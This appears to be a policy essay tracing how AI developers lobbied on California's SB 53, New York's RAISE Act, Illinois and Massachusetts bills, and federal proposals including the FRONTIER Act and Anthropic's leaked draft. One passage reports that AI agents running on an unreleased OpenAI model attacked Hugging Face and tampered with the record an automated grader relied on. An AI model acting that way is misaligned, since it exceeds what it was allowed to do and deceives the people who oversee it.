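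Legislators made the bill less strict on 5 September 2025. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so the largest fine for a violation by a company at the threshold is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Other amendments took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, ended the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The committee wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and it called the new enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

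Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after those amendments and three weeks before Newsom signed it. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Amodei's claim is therefore accurate for this bill.

Anthropic's endorsement also included an admission of strength 2, the one about competition. It wrote that without the bill, competition might push the developers of ever stronger models to "dial back" their work on safety and disclosure. SB 53 addresses only the disclosure half of that problem. It stops a developer from quietly ending its disclosures, but a developer can still weaken its safety measures by revising its framework and explaining why.

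Anthropic would have had to change little to comply with SB 53, since by its own account the bill would formalize what it and many other developers already did. It wanted California to go further. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just taken a similar power away from the attorney general. Anthropic did not ask them to restore the audits, although it had written in 2024 that outsiders couldn't verify whether a company followed its framework.

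SB 53 also gave Anthropic much of what it had requested during the debate over SB 1047. Developers had 15 days to report an incident, and the whistleblower rules did not cover contractors. The state could punish a company for ignoring its framework or lying about it, but would not judge whether the framework was good enough. The main omission was liability for a developer whose poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe, which Anthropic itself had proposed. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Wiener described SB 53 as a bill about transparency rather than liability. In its endorsement, Anthropic complained that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the previous year's efforts. This was harsher than Amodei's August 2024 letter, in which he wrote that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

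### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it became law. On 11 August 2025, while the bill still included audits, Chris Lehane instead sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer signed a comparable framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified either way, because it had announced a week before the letter that it would sign the EU code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for abilities that matter to national security.

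Because the federal agreement was voluntary, Lehane's plan would have let a company satisfy a state law by making a voluntary commitment to the federal government. He argued, fairly, that federal agencies can run tests that need secret information and states can't. But SB 53 was about disclosure, and a testing agreement doesn't give the public a safety framework or protect an employee who reports a danger.

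When Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonization with the federal government, Nolan reports. It was presumably referring to a clause that lets the state accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. The clause is much narrower than what Lehane had asked for, and it leaves out the EU code.

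It is less clear whether OpenAI worked against the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against SB 53. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, lists OpenAI and Meta among the companies that did not publicly oppose it. Both accounts could be true, because companies can lobby in private. Lehane didn't name the bill in his letter, but following his advice would have excused OpenAI from it. "Has supported" is accurate for SB 53 only if it refers to what OpenAI said after the bill became law.

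### The other developers and their trade groups

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded the developers' positions in November 2025. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found no public stance on SB 53 from Meta or xAI. For Google, it listed only opposition from TechNet, a trade group that represents the company. It did not assess Microsoft. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta's spokesman called it "a positive step".

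TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told legislators they would oppose SB 53 unless it changed further. The Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Google belongs to that group too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). As with SB 1047, membership doesn't prove that a company agreed with its trade group, but Google stayed publicly silent while its groups argued against the bill.

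The trade groups objected that SB 53 exempted small developers, even though DeepSeek in China had shown that a small company can build a powerful model. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite complaint, that the law risked "squeezing out startups". Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the worry about startups overblown, because the law covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The objection about small developers is the better of the two, and Anthropic had a similar worry about the computing threshold. But it is a reason for a broader law, and the trade groups also wanted the bill to require less of the developers it did cover.

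For instance, they thought companies didn't need to send the state a summary of internal risks every three months, and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the information. The security worry is reasonable. But the need for the summaries became more obvious in July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face.

### New York's RAISE Act, as passed

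New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #57*). Unlike SB 53, the bill would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). This rule was close to the central rule of SB 1047.

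After the vote, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote publicly that the company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought some definitions were too broad, that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would produce needless reports, and that a developer might have no chance to correct its safety plan before the state enforced the law. He warned that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations would be a real risk to smaller companies. He thought state bills should focus narrowly on transparency.

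Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, called parts of this misleading. He replied that the act covered only companies spending more than $100 million on the computing for their final training runs, and that courts normally reserve the largest fines for severe violations. He said New York's financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks, and a developer's first report would only need to be short. He thought letting developers correct violations first would leave the attorney general with almost no power. Bores was right about small companies, since a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model isn't small in the usual sense. Clark's other concerns were arguable, but his company would have been subject to the law, and he didn't endorse the bill.

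After failing to stop New York's RAISE Act in the legislature, the trade groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. Its Google advertisements against the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Meta opposed the act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also reports that an industry group with ties to Google opposed the act and that xAI took no public stance.

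### What Hochul changed

Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul proposed in December to replace the entire text of RAISE with that of SB 53, with minimal changes. The revision would remove key provisions that the technology industry opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). The bill's sponsors won back a handful of stronger terms, City & State (2025) reported. Hochul signed the act on 19 December "on the basis of this agreement", according to her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

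| | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers defined by | Computing used in training | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Safety plan | Required before release | Required, but not before release | Required |
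| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| New state office that can write rules | None | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services | None |

The industry's biggest win was the removal of RAISE's ban on release. The ban would have given the state a legal standard for deciding whether a company should have released a model, but RAISE is now a transparency law like SB 53. The amendments also cut fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some safety advocates said the amendments considerably watered down the act, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

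Sources disagree on whether the amendments also removed a duty to hire an independent auditor. Cooley says they did, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators had already removed it in an earlier amendment. MultiState is probably right, because Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the version that passed in June as requiring annual safety reviews and mentions no outside auditor. If so, the industry had won this point before Hochul became involved.

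The final act is stronger than SB 53 mainly because of the new office. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements with the state, renew them every two years, and pay for the office. The office can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so New York could extend the law without another vote. Anthropic had asked for something similar in California, saying regulators should be able to update the rules.

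### What they said when Hochul signed

Andrews, citing *The New York Times*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for RAISE when Hochul signed it. Lehane said OpenAI still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025), one of the groups through which Meta had opposed the act, thanked Hochul and called aligning New York's law largely with California's "a positive step".

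Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers come around to positions it had advocated for years. That is a fair description of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before the vote and OpenAI endorsed much later. It fits RAISE less well, because Anthropic criticized the bill that the legislature passed, and both companies welcomed the weaker final version in the same week. At most, Anthropic can be credited with "helping to pass" the final text of RAISE, and the public evidence for that is its statement at the signing.

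A year after Clark wrote that state bills should stick to transparency, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Less than three months earlier, Hochul had signed changes to RAISE that removed its ban on releasing such models. Amodei said the risks had become clear only in the previous few months, which may explain the change in position. But RAISE's original ban was milder than his proposal, because New York would have had to go to court after a company had broken the rule.

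### Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Like SB 53 and RAISE, it centres on a published safety framework, but it also requires annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS compared the state bills and found that SB 53 and RAISE only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. California's legislators added a requirement for outside checks in July 2025 but removed it within weeks. A Michigan bill includes a similar requirement but is not close to passing.

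An audit could make a transparency law much stronger. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, but it must first learn of the failure from the company's reports or from an employee who comes forward. An auditor would look for such failures, although, like the auditors in the White House Accord, it would check the company against its own promises.

In an essay published on 10 June, before the governor signed SB 315, Amodei named it among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. The timing of OpenAI's support is less clear, because Lehane's post came two months after the signing and gives no dates.

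On Massachusetts, Lehane wrote only that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the frontier safety legislation under consideration there, which does not necessarily mean it supported the whole bill. The Massachusetts bill that CSIS examined, S. 2630, did not require audits, only disclosure of whether developers used outside evaluators. Either legislators had since proposed something stronger or OpenAI was asking them to. In both cases, OpenAI now favoured in one state a requirement like the one California's bill contained when Lehane wrote his August 2025 letter.

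### OpenAI asks California for more

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should be stricter. The team wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, in case the models broke into computer systems or obtained confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. This was the first clear evidence of OpenAI supporting an expansion of a state's frontier safety law.

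The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had exposed a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack fits none of these three, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did tamper with the record that an automated grader relied on, but lawyers could argue either way about whether that qualifies. OpenAI would have had its own reasons to want clearer rules, since its conduct was already under scrutiny.

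Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to hire more safety staff and buy more monitoring technology. But he added that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about compliance costs in 2025, when it was asking states to do less. The threat to startups is limited as long as the strictest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A moat is more plausible if California lowers that threshold, or if a rival has just passed it and has far less money than OpenAI.

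On 9 September, Lehane endorsed the four California bills that the legislature had just passed. According to Lehane, one of them, SB 813, creates a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence. He still preferred that Congress set any requirement for frontier developers to undergo technical assessments, so that assessors would face consistent standards for their qualifications and security, but he accepted that California could go first.

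The other two, AB 1864 on synthetic genes and SB 1119 on children's chatbots, are less closely related to the dangers of frontier models. SB 1119 would make companion chatbot companies check users' ages, assess risks to children, submit to independent audits and provide parental controls. Of the four bills, it probably places the most direct duties on OpenAI's own products. OpenAI already supported SB 1119 before 9 September. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), it told Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill.

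Lehane didn't say which of the four bills OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse. He attributed the change of mind to the jump in capabilities, which better explains support for bills about auditors and biological weapons than for one about children's chatbots. By then OpenAI could influence only Newsom's decision on whether to sign.

Lehane also changed his view of the states' role. In August 2025 he wanted California to defer to federal and European arrangements. In September 2026 he wanted states to agree on common safeguards that Congress could eventually write into national law, which he called "reverse federalism". He added that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". That caveat matters because Hochul removed the ban on releasing dangerous models from New York's law to bring it into line with California's.

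## What did they do in Washington and Brussels?

In 2026 OpenAI wanted states to write safeguards that Congress could copy, but in March 2025 it had asked the White House for relief from state AI bills. In its response to the administration's request for comments on a national AI plan, OpenAI counted 781 such bills introduced that year. It proposed that developers voluntarily give federal officials access to their models and findings, and in return be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) described this as a proposal to make any federal requirements "entirely voluntary".

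This was a request to preempt state laws without creating any federal duty to replace them. A month later, OpenAI published the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival is careless. If the White House had granted the request, no state law on frontier models could have stopped OpenAI from using that clause.

Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models that month. Anthropic didn't, but it asked for government testing of models for national security risks and for tighter controls on chip exports.

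### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Altman told senators that he couldn't imagine complying with fifty different sets of regulation and that he wanted one light federal framework. Two weeks later, on 22 May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, but it contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

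Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in his *New York Times* article of 5 June. He argued that AI would change too much in ten years for the ban to make sense, and that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. But he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws once Congress had passed one. Brennan and colleagues welcomed his opposition to the moratorium but thought his alternative was dangerous, because they feared a law written by the industry that required only disclosure and prevented states from requiring more. Sixteen months later Anthropic circulated a draft bill that came close to the law they had feared.

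Most of the industry supported the moratorium. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it, although Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, publicly criticized it. The US Chamber of Commerce sent a letter of support on behalf of hundreds of businesses. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

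Amodei published his article four weeks before the vote, early enough to influence it, and against the wishes of his competitors. It probably didn't decide the result, because governors and attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban.

### The administration acts without Congress

A second attempt to pass preemption, as part of the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal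 Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, which is the usual legal view. But the administration could still influence legislators. In February it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections, roughly what California had enacted. So the White House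 was opposing even the lightest kind of law that any frontier developer had endorsed.

Musk's xAI went beyond lobbying and sued over Colorado's law, as did the Justice Department. That law covered the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version that EPIC says lacks many of the original's safety and testing requirements. The suits don't fully explain the change, because the legislature had already postponed the law.

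The administration disliked regulation but still acted against developers. It banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. When developers called for a slower pace that autumn, Trump dismissed the calls as "negative forces". So by October Anthropic had reason to want a federal law but also to fear whoever would enforce it.

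### The bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, though members had proposed several. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had outlined a licensing law in 2023, proposed the oldest one in the table. The others date from 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before release | Not passed | No known endorsement |
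| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) and four others | Publish risk plans, report incidents, admit independent auditors | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | OpenAI supports the audit provision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Never build AI that surpasses human intellect; pause advanced development until federal rules exist | Not passed | No known endorsement; Amodei rejects a pause |
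| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Jayapal (Democrat) | Obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years | Outline | No known endorsement |

The FRONTIER Act has had the most attention from the companies. It began as one part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its terms. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million for the whole violation. In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies build models. The freeze and the duties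 would both then have expired unless Congress renewed them.

That exchange drew a letter of protest from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Fiefia, who signed it, said at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The sponsors had narrowed the preemption by the time they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the earlier draft, then backed the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

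The new bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their duties would grow with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let federal officials write detailed rules and shut down a model in an emergency, powers that the state laws lack or have only in part.

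Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the whole House in December. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trahan published an outline of a stronger version. It would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law, let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, and require companies to disclose and audit their work on recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

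A Democratic Congress doesn't guarantee that the FRONTIER Act becomes law. The bill lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and her co-authors give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That gives Republicans who want preemption bargaining power, and makes a developer with friends in both parties more useful to the sponsors if it supports the bill by name.

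### OpenAI and the audit clause

On 14 September 2026 Chris Lehane met one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors at the Capitol and said that OpenAI could support the bill's requirement for independent verification. The next day Politico reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes his statement as an endorsement of the plan for outside reviews.

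OpenAI supported the bill before it had a hearing, early enough to influence its text, whereas it endorsed four California bills only after the legislature had passed them. The requirement would also apply to OpenAI itself. Supporting it was a large change from March 2025, when OpenAI wanted every federal arrangement to be voluntary.

But OpenAI supported one provision, the audits. A company can support audits and still oppose giving officials the power to write rules for auditors or act on their findings, and those are the parts of the FRONTIER Act that could force a developer to change its plans. OpenAI had also supported transparency laws, which are similar to audits in that they let the government learn what a company is doing without requiring the company to change it.

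According to Diario Libre's headline, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported mandatory external audits. They were supporting the policy, not this bill, and a month later it became clear that Anthropic had a different bill in mind.

### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the company's June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That claim can be checked against the June text, in which Anthropic said it wanted a power to block or deter dangerous releases, one that went "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". It also opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework.

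Under the October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could do so.

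Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why this would be hard. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, so the department would have to prove its case from the beginning. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably do so anyway, since the government's whole case would be about that danger. The requirement that the risk be imminent is a more serious obstacle. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the risk might be large for months before anyone could show that an attack was about to happen.

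The table compares the June framework with the October draft and with the two versions of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for outside evaluators | Governments and industry set them | None; evaluators register and certify themselves | Evaluators need a licence | A larger role for independent verification |
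| Power over a dangerous model | Government can block or deter deployment | A court can suspend it if the risk is imminent | Officials have an emergency shutdown power | Officials can also order a developer to fix its safeguards |
| State laws on the same subjects | Stay, unless the federal law is as strong as this framework | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them | Stay if they are stronger |

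The draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework on all three points. It was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which had been before Congress since July, on evaluators and the power to block a model. By its own condition, Anthropic should not have proposed preemption with this draft. Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and so might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

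Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI preferred the FRONTIER Act but called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. He noted that its auditors would work with a company continuously and have clearer rights to information. Hashim praised its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock also thought a company might sensibly want to limit shutdown powers and rule-making if it didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for such distrust after its suspension in June.

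Distrust of the president explains the judge, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, since a licensing scheme with clear criteria would give a hostile president little to abuse. Bullock predicted that without licences auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome inspection. Distrust of the president also gives no reason to take power from the states, which are the obvious alternative if the federal government is the problem.

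Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Six weeks later, in his November essay, Amodei proposed much stronger rules, including a government power to block training, and promised to make such a law one of his "top priorities".

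In a post that Common Dreams reproduces, Bullock called Amodei's essay "very good" but said that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, its own draft, which did none of what Amodei now described. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws in practice. As a test, he proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Trahan's outline is close to that bill, with its floor for state laws, its audits of recursive self-improvement and its power to order corrections. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so Anthropic's silence up to then is weak evidence, and its response to the full text will be much better evidence.

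According to the public record up to early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had endorsed an entire federal frontier safety bill written by a member of Congress.

### The proposals nobody endorsed

Two of the proposals are closer to what the companies' leaders have said they want than the lack of endorsements suggests. Pramila Jayapal's charter framework resembles the licence that Altman described to the Senate in 2023. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), AI companies would need a federal charter, those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve it, the government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Unlike Altman's proposal, the framework would bar a chartered company from owning both computing infrastructure and the AI systems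 that run on it. OpenAI and Google, which own both or plan to, would have good commercial reasons to object. Replacing an expert agency with a vote of Congress is also a poor way to judge whether a model is safe.

The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence is harder for AI developers to support. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI would give up superintelligence rather than lose human control, which suggests a conditional limit, while the bill's ban is permanent. The bill would also pause advanced development until federal regulation was in place, a pause that Amodei rejects. Casar replied to Amodei's essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

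The ban would also need a definition of a system that surpasses human intellectual ability, as do OpenAI's limits. Congress would find this hard to write because current models already exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others.

### The bills they do back by name

Developers have been less cautious about export controls. In his November essay Amodei supported three bills to restrict sales of advanced technology abroad, and OpenAI has backed all three, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips overseas, another would restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and the third would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The first two descriptions fit the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, parts of which lawmakers were trying to add to the defence bill that Congress had to pass by the end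 of the year.

So both companies can endorse a named federal bill while its outcome is still open, if they want to. These bills put the duties, and any lost sales, on chip and equipment makers. The two companies backed three bills that restrict other companies before they backed one that would restrict themselves, although the three do matter to Amodei's plan for a slower pace, which depends on export controls.

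Amodei's earlier claim that Anthropic supports binding rules is therefore best supported by its record in the states.

### The case for preemption

The developers' main argument for overriding state laws is that fifty different sets of rules would be costly and confusing. The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

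Those numbers are a poor measure of frontier safety regulation, because most state AI laws concern other matters, such as deepfakes or chatbots. Three states have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and all three follow the same pattern. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argued in the December debate that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is a good argument about laws on the use of AI, but it applies poorly to these three, which place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can simply meet the shorter deadline.

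OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that weapons risks need federal expertise, is stronger, but it has little bearing on disclosure.

The case against preempting state laws depends on what Congress puts in their place. Commenting on Anthropic's draft, Nat Purser of the evaluation group AVERI said that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Under the draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and it has not yet passed any.

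A floor, as Trahan proposes, avoids that problem, but somebody then has to decide which law is more protective. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report any incident, for example, California's law would be stricter for life-threatening incidents, which developers must report within 24 hours, and looser for the rest, which they have 15 days to report. A court could compare the laws clause by clause, keeping California's 24-hour rule and dropping its 15-day one, but a company might then face the mixture of rules that the industry complains about.

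Every developer that has taken a position would eventually like a single national standard, but they disagree on the terms. By late 2026, OpenAI wanted states to act until Congress did, while Amodei wanted states to be largely free to go further even after Congress acted.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies also pay lobbyists and, in some cases, fund election campaigns. Federal disclosure filings show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, more than four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company raises with the federal government, including taxes and contracts, so they are a better measure of access than of opposition to safety laws.

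Campaign money is easier to interpret, because the committees announce what they want. The largest committee on the industry's side, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It favours a single national framework and opposes state laws it regards as restrictive. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

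The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. OpenAI says that these are personal donations and that the company doesn't fund such committees, which is a fair legal distinction. But Leading the Future tried to end the career of the man who wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it has supported, and Brockman was one of the two people who wrote in November 2026 that society should limit superintelligence.

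In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group. When it announced the gift, Anthropic said it shared the group's opposition to preemption without stronger federal safeguards. Eight months later, Anthropic's own draft bill also proposed preemption without stronger federal safeguards. The company had nevertheless spent its own money to support people who might regulate it.

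Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and had committed about $65 million to them by early 2026. The committees focused on the states, where the binding laws were coming from.

It is hard to say what this spending achieved. The Democrats' majorities don't show which side's committees succeeded, because both Leading the Future and the groups linked to Public First backed candidates from both parties. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and her co-authors cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, but many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

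### Brussels: OpenAI and the AI Act

The European Union is the only place where every frontier developer already faces the kind of binding rule their leaders ask for, and the companies tried to shape that rule before it passed.

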